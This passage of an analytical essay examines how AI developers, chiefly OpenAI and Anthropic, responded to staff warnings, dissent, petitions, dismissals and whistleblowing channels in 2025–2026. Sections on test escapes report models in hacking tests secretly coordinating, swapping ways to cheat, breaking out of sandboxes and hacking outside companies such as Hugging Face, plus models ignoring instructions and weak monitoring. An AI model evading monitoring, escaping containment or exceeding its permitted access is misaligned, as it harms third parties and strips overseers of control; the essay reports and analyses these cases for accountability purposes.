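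O'Leary's letter of 26 February 2026 says that OpenAI had loosened its criteria for reporting accounts, partly because a user may never mention the target, means and timing of an attack, and that it would have reported this account under the new criteria. The letter dates the work with outside experts on these criteria to "several months" earlier, so some of it probably preceded the attack. If the relevant change did too, OpenAI had adopted something like the overruled employees' view before the attack but did not apply it to their case. A company that keeps a list of rejected warnings can review it whenever it changes the rule under which it rejected them. The list would be short compared with all the conversations that the automated systems flag.

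### The escapes from OpenAI's tests

AI developers test how well a model can hack by giving it practice targets inside a sandbox, a computer environment it is not supposed to be able to leave. In 2026, several of OpenAI's models escaped their sandboxes. Months earlier, two employees had emailed top executives that the company was not appropriately monitoring its newest models during testing. Reporters saw the messages, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), so the evidence for this warning does not depend on memory. Executives replied that the tests had to move forward as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no security protocols.

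Later events closely matched their concern. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* (2026) describes how a group of models taking a hacking test in May and June set up a secret message board, swapped ideas for cheating and eventually reached the internet. Staff spotted that escape and cleaned up the compromised system. Two days later the models broke out again, and nobody at OpenAI realised until July, when Hugging Face, which runs a platform for AI software, disclosed that unknown AI models had hacked it.

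The two employees had identified a missing precaution but, as far as anyone has reported, had not predicted a secret message board. One probably can't ask more of a warning about systems that behave in new ways. Security experts who commented after the hack recommended much the same precaution, along with running such tests on computers with no connection to an outside network.

Staff failed to act on some of what they saw before the hack, so better monitoring alone may not have prevented it. On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report on the hack. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI's account, in which the company saw models escaping their sandbox in late May and let the test continue. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) also distinguishes signs that OpenAI missed from signs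 on which it failed to act.

According to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the *Times* article, current employees and outside security researchers saw the exchange with executives as part of a wider pattern. The researchers had found flaws that exposed staff messages, source code and users' conversations, and said OpenAI had not taken their reports seriously at first. A company spokesman replied that OpenAI takes every safety report seriously, has internal channels for raising concerns, and recognises that it needs to improve faster.

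### Warnings with other endings, and accidents without warnings

These three cases all ended badly, so they cannot show what happens when a company listens. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe an earlier dispute at OpenAI that ended differently. In 2020 the company was supplying its language model to Replika, an app that let people create chatbot friends. Some users came to depend on their chatbots and said on social media that they needed them to manage depression or suicidal thoughts. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the model handled questions about suicide and eating disorders and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance.

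Employees argued in memos and on Slack about whether to let Replika use the model. Krueger and others thought it was risky, while some colleagues thought adults should be free to do as they liked. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for "adult content".

Of the public cases, this is the closest to a success, but the success was partial. The order of events suggests but does not prove that the objectors had some influence. The ban covered sexual material, which does little to reduce the danger to people in distress that Krueger's tests had found. By late 2025 OpenAI was planning to let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT, and families were suing the company over deaths. Krueger told the *Times* that some of the harm to users had been foreseen.

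A clear false alarm is harder to find. One possible example involves a more human-sounding voice that OpenAI introduced in 2024. Outside testers thanked the chatbot more often when it used the voice, and told it "I'll miss you" when the testing ended. The feature prompted OpenAI's researchers to conduct the company's first study of how ChatGPT affects users' emotional wellbeing. They worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, surveying more than 4,000 users and following 981 people for a month.

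The voice made no difference. The people who fared worst were those who used ChatGPT the most, although unhappy people may also be more inclined to use it heavily. The worry about the voice seems to have been mistaken, but checking it led the researchers to a pattern that deserved more attention. Recording the concern only as "unfounded" would leave out this finding.

Some warnings are hard to judge. In 2024, according to a report carried by the Sun Journal, some members of OpenAI's safety team felt pressured to rush new tests for catastrophic dangers so that the original GPT-4o could launch in May. Before the testing began, the company had invited employees to a party for the model. The launch caused no catastrophe, but a single case is very weak evidence that the staff were wrong. The people who described the pressure spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation, but that does not show what,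 if anything, they had told their managers.

Other accidents seem to have taken everyone by surprise. In 2026 Meta told one of its models to hack a fictitious company in a test, and the model broke into a real company whose website had the same name. Irregular, a contractor that helped run the test, had mistakenly given the model access to the internet. Anthropic's models also hacked outside companies in three cases, which Anthropic traced to the same mistake. No warning from staff at either developer is publicly known. If nobody at either developer knew about the contractor's error, receptive managers would not have helped.

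Whether people foresaw an accident depends partly on how specific their warning had to be. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, thinks OpenAI and Anthropic were both moving too fast to do things well. An employee at either company who had complained about haste, or had asked for tests to run offline, would have given a warning of sorts about Irregular's mistake without having heard of it. But a complaint about haste fits almost any accident, so it gives managers little idea of what to fix.

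### Whether to look at the warning or at the response

| Case | What staff warned about | How the company responded | Time from warning to harm | When the warning became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika, 2020–21 | People in distress were relying on the model | It parted from Replika and banned "adult content" | Four or five years, counting from Replika to the crises of 2025 | By 2025 |
| GPT-4o update | The model felt off | It launched because users liked the model | Days | A week after the launch |
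| Tumbler Ridge | A user might become violent | It closed the account but did not tell the police | About eight months | The month of the attack |
| OpenAI's test escapes | Tests had too little monitoring | Executives cited the release schedule | Months | About two months after the hack became public |
| Anthropic's and Meta's test escapes | No known warning | None | None | Never |

An insider who wanted to know whether a particular product was dangerous would have learned most from the warnings themselves. Staff had raised concerns about the new model's manner, one ChatGPT user and the monitoring of certain tests, and in each case the trouble came from what they had flagged. None of them could have reliably estimated the probability of harm, but they could have told someone what to check first.

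The responses are better evidence about how the company would treat the next warning. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead to meet the release date, and they would have given the same answer whether the monitoring was excellent or dreadful. The two employees could therefore learn nothing about the monitoring from that answer, though it gave them a good idea of their chances if they objected to anything else that threatened the schedule.

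By that standard, the Tumbler Ridge decision was the best of the three refusals. Employees discussed the case, and leaders applied a rule that implied what evidence would have changed the outcome. The GPT-4o managers also relied on evidence, though flattery could distort it. Yet the most carefully reasoned refusal came before eight deaths, and the most dismissive before a computer break-in. Three cases are far too few to establish how the quality of a company's reasoning relates to the harm that follows, but they do show that the size of a disaster is a poor measure of how badly managers treated the person who warned them.

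Receptiveness also comes in degrees, as these cases illustrate. OpenAI had a team responsible for saying when a model felt wrong and reviewers responsible for raising concerns about violent users. It invited both groups' opinions, and there is no report that it punished anyone for giving them. Both might have scored well on a questionnaire about psychological safety, but they didn't have enough influence over the decisions.

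Outsiders could not have used any of the three warnings, because they learned of each one only after the harm. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that in October 2026 OpenAI dismissed safety staff who had been involved in investigating the hack. The dismissals also came too late to warn anyone about the hack. The closest thing to an early public sign was the 2024 report about rushed testing. A reader who took it seriously would have expected OpenAI to put release dates ahead of safety work again, and according to the *Times*, executives did so about two years later.

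That prediction would have been less useful than it seems for identifying which developers would have accidents. Google, Meta and Anthropic all disclosed that their models had left test environments and attacked other computers, according to 杨's summary, so a published record of rushing the safety staff did not distinguish the developers that had escapes from those that did not. Such a record may have been related to the number of incidents, since OpenAI had the most incidents of worrying behaviour, and experts regarded some of them as the most troubling. But a developer that looks harder for such behaviour, or discloses more of it, will also report more incidents.

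### Why public cases exaggerate the value of warnings

All three warnings became public because something went wrong. After an accident, journalists look for people who saw it coming, lawyers demand documents, and employees who kept quiet for months decide they no longer should. When a manager listens and fixes the problem, no one has much reason to call a reporter, and the company may prefer not to disclose it. People whose warnings turn out to be wrong are also unlikely to bring them up.

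The effect on what the public sees can be very large. The example below uses invented results for 100 serious warnings from staff at one developer.

| | The warning was right | The warning was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Managers acted on it | 6 | 30 |
| Managers rejected it | 4 | 60 |
| Total | 10 | 90 |
| The public heard about it | 3 | 1 |

If managers had rejected all four warnings that became public, a newspaper reader would find that three of those four rejected warnings were correct. Of all 64 rejected warnings, only 4, or 6 percent, were correct. The managers also did better than the reader would guess, since they acted on 60 percent of the correct warnings and only a third of the wrong ones.

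Public cases are a biased sample because right and wrong warnings become public at different rates. In the example, the public hears about 3 in 10 of the right warnings and 1 in 90 of the wrong ones, so a right warning is 27 times as likely to become public. If the rates were equal, even a few public cases would give an unbiased, though imprecise, picture. Nobody knows either rate for any AI developer.

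The same four public cases could also come from a company with much better warnings and much worse managers. If staff gave 20 warnings, half of them right, and managers rejected all 20, newspapers might still have reported only three of the correct warnings and one of the wrong ones. To tell the two companies apart, an observer would need to know how many warnings never became public and what happened to them.

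Another problem is that a search begun after an accident will often find a warning, whether or not the warning was any good. If 300 employees a year write to a manager about some weakness in security, and their messages cover 20 subjects, each subject attracts 15 messages on average. Whatever then goes wrong, somebody will have written about it. The two OpenAI employees stand out from such cases because they wrote to top executives about how the company was testing its newest models. But we would need to see all the other security complaints that executives received that year to know how far they stand out.

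Hindsight affects how people judge managers in the same way. Responding to the *Times* article, the AI critic Gary Marcus wrote that OpenAI should replace its management (Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*). The executives' reply deserves criticism because it ignored the question the employees had raised, and it would deserve just as much if the models had stayed in their sandbox.

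The public can learn that a developer made a good decision without learning whether staff warnings led to it. In August 2026 OpenAI delayed a model called Astra out of concern that hackers could use it to outpace the people defending computer systems. Employees may have spent weeks arguing for the delay, or executives may have chosen it themselves after two weeks of terrible publicity. Outsiders can't tell which happened, so they can't include the case alongside the three failures as an example of a warning that worked.

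The known cases are also a poor basis for comparing companies. Most involve OpenAI, partly because its current and former staff have talked to reporters so often. The lack of similar known cases at other developers is therefore weak evidence that they listen to staff better.

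## Staff dissent about the pace of AI development

The warnings about GPT-4o, the Tumbler Ridge account and OpenAI's tests each concerned something specific. Some employees object more broadly that their company, or the whole industry, is making models more powerful faster than anyone can make them safe. An employee with this view might approve of every launch this year and still want the company to stop training its next model.

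No single outcome can prove such an objection right or wrong. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, Stanciuc reports. If that happened, nobody would be left to assess his estimate. Ten years without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence against it, because a safe decade is likely even if the risk is 10 percent. An observer who initially thought that estimate and a sceptic's estimate of 0.1 percent were equally likely to be correct should lower their confidence in the higher one only from 50 percent to 47 percent.

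Some parts of the objection to the pace of development are easier to check than others. Investigators can find out whether a company skipped tests to meet a deadline. It is harder to know whether one company would make the world safer by slowing down alone, because that depends on what its rivals would do. Whether private companies should make such decisions at all is partly a question of values, on which safety researchers have no special authority.

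### Departures from OpenAI in 2024

In April 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people. In June he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had sent board members a memo criticising the company's defences against foreign spies. By his account, OpenAI said it fired him for sharing a document about safety with three outside researchers. He said he had removed anything sensitive from it and that colleagues often asked outsiders for comments this way. OpenAI said his security concerns had not led to his dismissal.

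The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and soon joined Anthropic. Current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then published an open letter asking for protection from retaliation. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*.

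Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on how ready it was for very capable AI, left that October. He wrote that no developer was ready and that OpenAI's leaders would probably not dispute this.

Resignations like these can reduce dissent inside a company without making it safer. Leike's move left OpenAI with one fewer internal critic and Anthropic with one more, though neither company had changed how it trained its models. The move did not end the dispute, and in February 2026 safety researchers left both companies within about a week, according to *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026).

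### From the petition to the pause

On 28 July 2026, soon after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, employees of several developers published a petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It warns that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow the whole industry, but does not ask any company to slow down now. The petition had 1,134 signatures at its launch, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and Willison later put the number at 1,324.

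Signing the petition was not dissent at every company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it, so Anthropic employees who signed were agreeing with him. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed too.

The petition may have informed employees about each other's views more than it pressured their managers. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, another AI company, signed partly to "establish common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Worried employees can see from a public list of more than a thousand names how many colleagues share their worry.

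Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns from enormous amounts of data. According to Stanciuc, Coxon argued that the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He also argued that researchers saw the dangers but carried on because they expected a competitor to go faster if they stopped, and that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

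Several current colleagues publicly endorsed these concerns, as did employees of OpenAI. On 10 September Mikita Balesni, an OpenAI safety researcher, posted that AI was more than 10 percent likely to kill all humans. The next day his colleague Tomek Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) quotes both posts.

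Amodei published an essay that month, "We Must Pace the Frontier", calling for the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI backed the plan. Farrell (2026), in *Staff at Anthropic and Open AI sound alarm on advanced models*, notes that the plan has a major condition, which is that authoritarian governments such as China's would have to cooperate. Coxon's resignation may have affected when Amodei wrote the essay, but it cannot have first persuaded him, because he had signed the petition six weeks earlier.

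According to OpenAI's November 2026 post "Managing frontier AI risk", the company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. During the pause it also cancelled the release of Astra 6.1, a model that had often ignored instructions.

### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October, the day the pause ended, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three employees, Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three worked on safety and had recently posted about the dangers of AI. OpenAI said an investigation had confirmed that they mishandled sensitive information and broke its policies and "the trust essential to our work".

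The three replied on 8 October with a public letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking to *The Information*, a technology news site, a story about a new kind of model that would be harder to monitor. They say the leak damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits for such models. They also gave separate accounts of why OpenAI had fired them.

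| Researcher | Relevant work | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI asked to examine the Hugging Face hack | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | An effort to get several companies to keep their models monitorable | He spoke too much to outside safety groups | He removed sensitive details first, and senior people supported the work |
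| Wang | Safety cases, which set out the evidence that a system is safe | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting, and IT staff failed to remove it when she asked |

Wang's account concedes that she opened a sensitive email. The letter says this was an accident, which she reported to the executive within minutes.

OpenAI told NPR that the three safety researchers it fired had each violated policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). It also shared an internal memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) noted that the company still gave no specifics.

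According to reports later in October, OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt was then a researcher at Redwood Research, which had examined the hack with METR. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) adds that the company suspected them of leaking model designs. The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. Disappearing messages make both claims harder to check, because they can remove evidence for either one.

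Nobody disputes that OpenAI fired three safety employees, that two of them had worked on its investigation of the hack, or that their jobs involved outside organisations. The two sides disagree about whether the three shared anything confidential, whether OpenAI's rules forbade what they did, and whether OpenAI's stated reasons for firing them were the real ones.

OpenAI had some reason to fear leaks. Free Press Journal also reports the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. But the letter says that OpenAI was still writing the relevant policies during the hack investigation, and that the three followed the norms of the time. Aschenbrenner had made much the same argument two years earlier about sharing a document with outside researchers. If both accounts are accurate, OpenAI had not told its safety staff clearly what they could share, whatever its motives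 for the dismissals.

### Telling retaliation from enforcement

OpenAI could have retaliated against the three researchers even if they broke a rule, by enforcing that rule mainly against critics. Suppose 40 employees had broken the same rule and ten of them were public critics. If OpenAI fired three of the critics and none of the other 30, an observer should suspect retaliation. If it also fired nine of the others, critics and non-critics would have been fired at the same 30 percent rate.

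Even treating known offenders equally would not be enough, because a company can only punish the breaches it finds. It would also have to search the phones of quiet employees as readily as those of outspoken ones.

Twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman on 29 October with 11 sets of questions, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. They asked what the three had shared, why it justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. To tell whether the dismissals were retaliation or rule enforcement, they would also need to know how the company treated people who broke the same rules without criticising it.

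The representatives gave OpenAI until 13 November to reply. They also asked it to continue its pause until independent oversight existed, although OpenAI later said the pause had ended four weeks earlier. Members of Congress apparently did not know whether OpenAI was training its strongest models, so ordinary observers had little chance of knowing why it had stopped. No lawsuit by the three researchers had become public by early December.

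Until the dismissals, OpenAI seems to have been unusually tolerant of its staff's opinions. Korbak criticised it publicly under his own name and kept his job for about three more weeks. The stated reason for firing him concerned information rather than criticism. Researchers could therefore say publicly that AI had a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, but they could not publish the test results that worried them.

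Vague reasons for dismissal can also frighten people more than a strict rule would. Employees who know exactly which documents are secret can safely discuss the rest, but if they don't know why three colleagues were dismissed, they may stop talking to outside experts altogether. The letter reports that former colleagues had become afraid to speak, though the people who wrote it are hardly neutral on this. In its memo, OpenAI "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included telling employees clearly how they may work with outside safety groups. Doing so would show at least its employees that the agreement was sincere.

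### Dissent after the dismissals

Within days of the dismissals, David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, explained in *The Atlantic* why he had quit. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error", an approach he thought too dangerous for more capable AI. He wanted AI companies to plan slowly and carefully and use layers of backup, as nuclear plants do, so that no single human mistake could lead to disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, improving live monitoring and working more with outside testers.

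Robinson's criticism is easier to test than a prediction of extinction. An auditor could look for places where one mistake, like the contractor's error that gave models from Anthropic and Meta internet access, would be enough to release a model. But nuclear-style engineering would not settle how a company should treat dissent, since some nuclear plants have ignored or punished workers who raised concerns.

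*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that in November many employees of the two companies doubted that their strongest internal models could be released safely. The report is based on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates. In some internal tests, the models had proved difficult or impossible to control. Some researchers thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees said executives were out of touch with the severity of the risks.

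The report doesn't establish how many employees share these doubts. The two companies had about 16,000 staff combined in July, based on LinkedIn profiles, so two dozen people would be about 0.15 percent of them. But sources can describe a debate that involves many more people.

The researcher Mills quotes at most length is anonymous, whereas Korbak and Balesni had posted under their own names in September. This may be because the dismissals frightened people, or because the subject had changed. Describing how an unreleased model behaved reveals confidential information, whereas estimating the chance of extinction does not.

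Some employees proposed keeping the strongest models inside the company. This would address objections to releasing the models, but not to the pace of development. Unreleased models carried out the Hugging Face hack, and Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Outsiders who saw fewer launches might think a developer had become more cautious, even if it was training models as fast as ever.

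### Agreeing with a critic and carrying on

Anthropic's response to Coxon was receptive in several ways. Senior staff answered him in public, and there is no report that the company punished the colleagues who took his side. Amodei said the industry should slow down, and he made a similar point when Anthropic sold shares to the public, even though this was awkward to tell new investors. The company nevertheless continued to build more powerful models.

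A receptive manager may still reject an objection, so Anthropic's decision to carry on does not by itself show that it wasn't listening. But its leaders largely accepted the objection and carried on anyway, so they owe their critics an explanation of why continuing is right despite the danger they acknowledge.

Their usual explanation is competition. Suppose the leaders think the chance that a catastrophe kills everyone is 10 percent if all developers race, 4 percent if they all slow down, and 9.9 percent if only Anthropic slows down. They could then agree with almost everything Coxon wrote and still say that slowing down alone would achieve little.

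On these invented figures, though, "little" would mean cutting the chance of killing eight billion people by a tenth of a percentage point, which would save eight million lives on average. No ordinary commercial reason could outweigh that. To justify continuing, the leaders would have to believe that slowing down while others continued would not reduce the danger at all, or that staying at the frontier does at least as much good, for instance by letting a more careful company influence regulation and study the strongest models.

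Either belief could be correct, and employees could help test both. They might ask how often a rival has copied Anthropic's precautions, or how many months a less careful competitor would gain from a pause. A manager who merely agrees that AI is frightening gives them nothing to examine. The company would help them more by saying which belief its decision rests on and what evidence would lead it to stop.

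Amodei's condition about authoritarian governments is partly an answer of this kind. It specifies what would have to change, but nobody at Anthropic can bring about that change by raising a concern with a manager. Anthropic also says that it may slow down even if doing so puts it at a disadvantage, and it told Mills that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. If staff concerns led to that delay, it is better evidence of receptiveness than public agreement is, but the company did not say whether they did.

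Fortune reports that some sceptics suspect AI companies of issuing warnings to make their products seem all-powerful. Coxon said that his fears were not a "marketing stunt", and the fact that he gave up his job makes that motive less plausible. The suspicion is harder to dismiss for executives, who can attract attention with their warnings and still keep their shares.

### Loud companies and quiet ones

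*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi, 2026) reproduces AI researcher Andrew Trask's count of how many employees had signed the petition on its first day. By that count, Anthropic would look much worse than Google if public dissent marked the most dangerous developers.

| Developer | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
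| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

A substantial number of Meta employees also signed, but xAI, the developer that is now part of SpaceX, was conspicuously missing.

The share of staff who sign a petition is the share who are worried multiplied by the share of those who are willing to sign. Anthropic's 9.8 percent could mean that 49 percent of its staff were worried and a fifth of those signed. Google's 1.9 percent could mean that its worried staff were just as willing to sign, but that only 9.5 percent of its staff were worried. It could equally mean that 47.5 percent were worried, almost as many as at Anthropic, but that they were much more reluctant to say so and only one in 25 of them signed.

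Hiring also affects these figures. Anthropic has long presented itself as the most safety-minded of the leading developers, so people who fear AI have more reason to work there. A developer that attracts few such people may see little dissent even if it doesn't intimidate its staff. Anthropic employees may also have found it easier to sign because Amodei, the chief executive, had signed, and his signature doesn't show how the company would treat someone who opposed him.

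Google's employees have spoken up about other subjects. In February 2026, 573 Google employees and 93 OpenAI employees signed an open letter asking both companies to refuse to let the US government use their AI for mass surveillance of Americans or autonomous weapons, according to WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter*. Google as a whole has far more staff than OpenAI, so the numbers do not show that its employees were more willing to sign. But they make it less likely that general fear explains why relatively few signed the petition about pace. A company may be open to dissent on one subject but not another, or its staff may care more about one of them.

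Developers whose staff have stayed quiet have not clearly been safer, since models from Google and Meta also escaped from tests. The silence at xAI is even harder to interpret. Staff may be afraid or indifferent, or those who would have signed may have already left.

Vocal dissent probably indicates that a company employs worried people and that they think they can speak. It is much weaker evidence that the company is more dangerous than its rivals. A sudden change in the amount of dissent at one company may be more informative, because the staff's general outlook seldom changes in a month. If 20 researchers who regularly criticised OpenAI under their own names had all stopped in the same month, an observer would have good reason to suspect that they had become afraid to speak.

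### Whether dissent changed any decisions

OpenAI made several decisions in 2026 that its critics might count as successes. Each of them also followed an incident or a failed test.

| Decision | Dissent that came before | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Promising outside evaluators ongoing access, 12 September | Coxon's resignation and posts by OpenAI staff | The Hugging Face hack, and Anthropic's decision to give evaluators more access |
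| Pausing work on its strongest models, 20 September | The same posts, and the petition | A research model gained limited internet access |
| Cancelling Astra 6.1, late September | The same | The model failed OpenAI's own safety tests |
| Adding new monitors, by late October | Two employees' warning about poor monitoring | The hack |

The pause came 12 days after Coxon's resignation, so OpenAI may have been responding to dissent. But an incident could be enough to cause a pause without a famous resignation, since OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused some evaluations in the summer after their models broke into real computer systems.

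Dissent may still have changed how OpenAI reacted to incidents. In late May its staff let a test continue after seeing models escape, but in September it stopped training for 11 days because one model had internet access, though only limited access. In between, OpenAI had suffered a humiliating hack, drawn attention from Congress and heard many employees say it was moving too fast. Any of these could explain the change, and the hack probably explains much of it.

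The new monitors are better evidence that incidents prompt action more than warnings do. In late October OpenAI announced that when it replayed the events, the monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. Executives had received the two employees' warning months before the hack, but the company acted on the problem only afterwards.

Dissent seems to have had more influence on OpenAI's politics. A source close to the Trump administration complained to Curi that researchers had "neutered" the company and that it was no longer a leader on policy. An opponent of the researchers has little reason to flatter them, though a frustrated negotiator may exaggerate their power. A White House official, however, called OpenAI an incredible partner. Researchers also complicated Anthropic's efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon.

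Leaders who sincerely fear a race but won't slow down alone have good reason to support rules that bind every developer. So do leaders who mainly want to calm their staff, if they expect the rules to be weak or never to pass. A developer's support is more convincing if the rules would delay its own next model, and if it keeps supporting them once they look likely to become law.

An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must put safety first and embrace regulation to keep their best researchers. If that is right, dissent may influence a company even when its managers reject all the dissenters' arguments, because they cannot easily build the next model without the people who object to it. But each objector who leaves gives up that influence, and those who remain may be more comfortable with the pace.

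## Reporting channels, legal protection and ways to measure receptiveness

A good reporting channel would let employees object without resigning or going public, and would get them an answer.

### What staff asked for in 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk by refusing to sign its exit agreement, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. Kokotajlo was one of the 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who signed that June's open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws did little for them, because those laws protect people who report illegal acts and many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked AI developers to:

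- make no agreement that forbids criticism about risks, and never punish such criticism by taking away vested equity;
- set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
- let staff raise concerns publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- refrain from retaliating against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

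Companies have the strongest reason to resist the demand about confidential information, because an employee who wrongly decides that the channels have failed could publish details of a security hole. But if employees can never go public, a company can suppress a warning just by responding slowly.

### Following a concern through a company's channel

Suppose the tester tells the launch manager that a week is too short to check the new model, gets no result, and wants to take the matter further. At OpenAI, the tester would rely on the *Raising Concerns Policy*, which OpenAI (2026) revised on 12 January. Anthropic's main public commitments are in the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks.

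| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What staff can report | Any good-faith concern that the company's AI could cause harm | Possible breaches of the scaling policy |
| Who receives it | The compliance team | The officer responsible for the policy, or an executive who does not report to that officer |
| Anonymity | Yes, with two-way messages | Yes |
| Deadline for a safety concern | None stated | "Promptly" |
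| When the board hears | When the compliance team thinks it appropriate | Every quarter, and promptly if a proven breach involves a material safety risk |
| Retaliation | Banned | Banned |

OpenAI lets staff report a much wider range of concerns than Anthropic does. Its examples of reportable concerns include gaps in launch processes, so the tester's complaint about the schedule qualifies. Contractors can use the channel too. At Anthropic, the tester would have to argue that a one-week test broke the scaling policy. That may be impossible if the policy doesn't specify how long tests must last, however dangerous the model is.

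Anthropic has the better route to the board. Its directors receive updates on all reports of possible breaches, including those that investigators could not substantiate, so an executive cannot keep a complaint from them by dismissing it. If a report concerns the officer in charge of the policy, at least one recipient must be a director, though that director need not be independent of management. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in the industry, notes in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) that reports about that officer went to the company's president under the separate reporting policy that Anthropic published in December 2025.

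The tester at Anthropic has another way to object. Every three to six months the company writes a report on the risks of its models and asks staff to criticise the draft before the chief executive approves it. The board then receives the criticism along with the report. Staff can use this process to say that testing was too limited without accusing anyone of breaking a rule, although a launch may well happen between two reports.

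OpenAI's deadlines apply to reports of misconduct. It aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. For some kinds of case, it may also check for retaliation 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes. Safety concerns go through a different process, which OpenAI says is not a formal investigation. The compliance team asks experts whether the right people are deciding with enough information, and may refer the concern to senior leaders or a board committee. OpenAI eventually tells an anonymous reporter that the review is over, which for the tester could be after the launch.

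But intentional violations of safety policies count as misconduct, so the tester's complaint would be handled faster if it accused the launch manager of deliberately breaking a rule than if it said the model might be dangerous. That gives staff a reason to turn a disagreement about the work into a personal conflict, the kind most consistently associated with poor performance.

OpenAI's ban on retaliation covers subtle forms such as isolating someone, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management." An exception like this is necessary, because otherwise a poor performer could avoid dismissal by filing a concern. But the exception could also permit the lower ratings that Burris found managers tend to give people who challenge them.

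Anonymity protects the tester only if the concern itself doesn't identify them. OpenAI says it cannot use technical data from its reporting line to find out who wrote a message. But if three people tested the model and two of them were happy with the schedule, the launch manager can tell that a complaint about the schedule came from the third.

Employees have some reason to be wary of internal channels. AIWI cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, in which 75 percent of successful whistleblowers had reported internally first, as had 95 percent of those in documented retaliation cases. These are different groups, so the true ratio could be quite different, but if both figures described the same population, people who reported internally first would have been about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as the others ((0.95 ÷ 0.75) ÷ (0.05 ÷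 0.25) = 6.3). Some of that difference may arise simply because an employer can't punish someone it doesn't know has complained.

OpenAI's policy allows staff to go to an outside authority without telling the company. The policy's examples are regulators, the police and legislators, but not independent evaluators. Contacts with such evaluators were part of the company's dispute with the three researchers it dismissed in October 2026. In a statement accompanying the policy, OpenAI (2026) says that confidentiality agreements still forbid current and former staff to reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects. Anthropic promises that no non-disparagement clause will stop anyone from raising safety concerns in public. Neither company promises in its policy to protect an employee who publishes confidential information after the reporting channels have failed, or provides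 the independent recipient requested in the 2024 letter.

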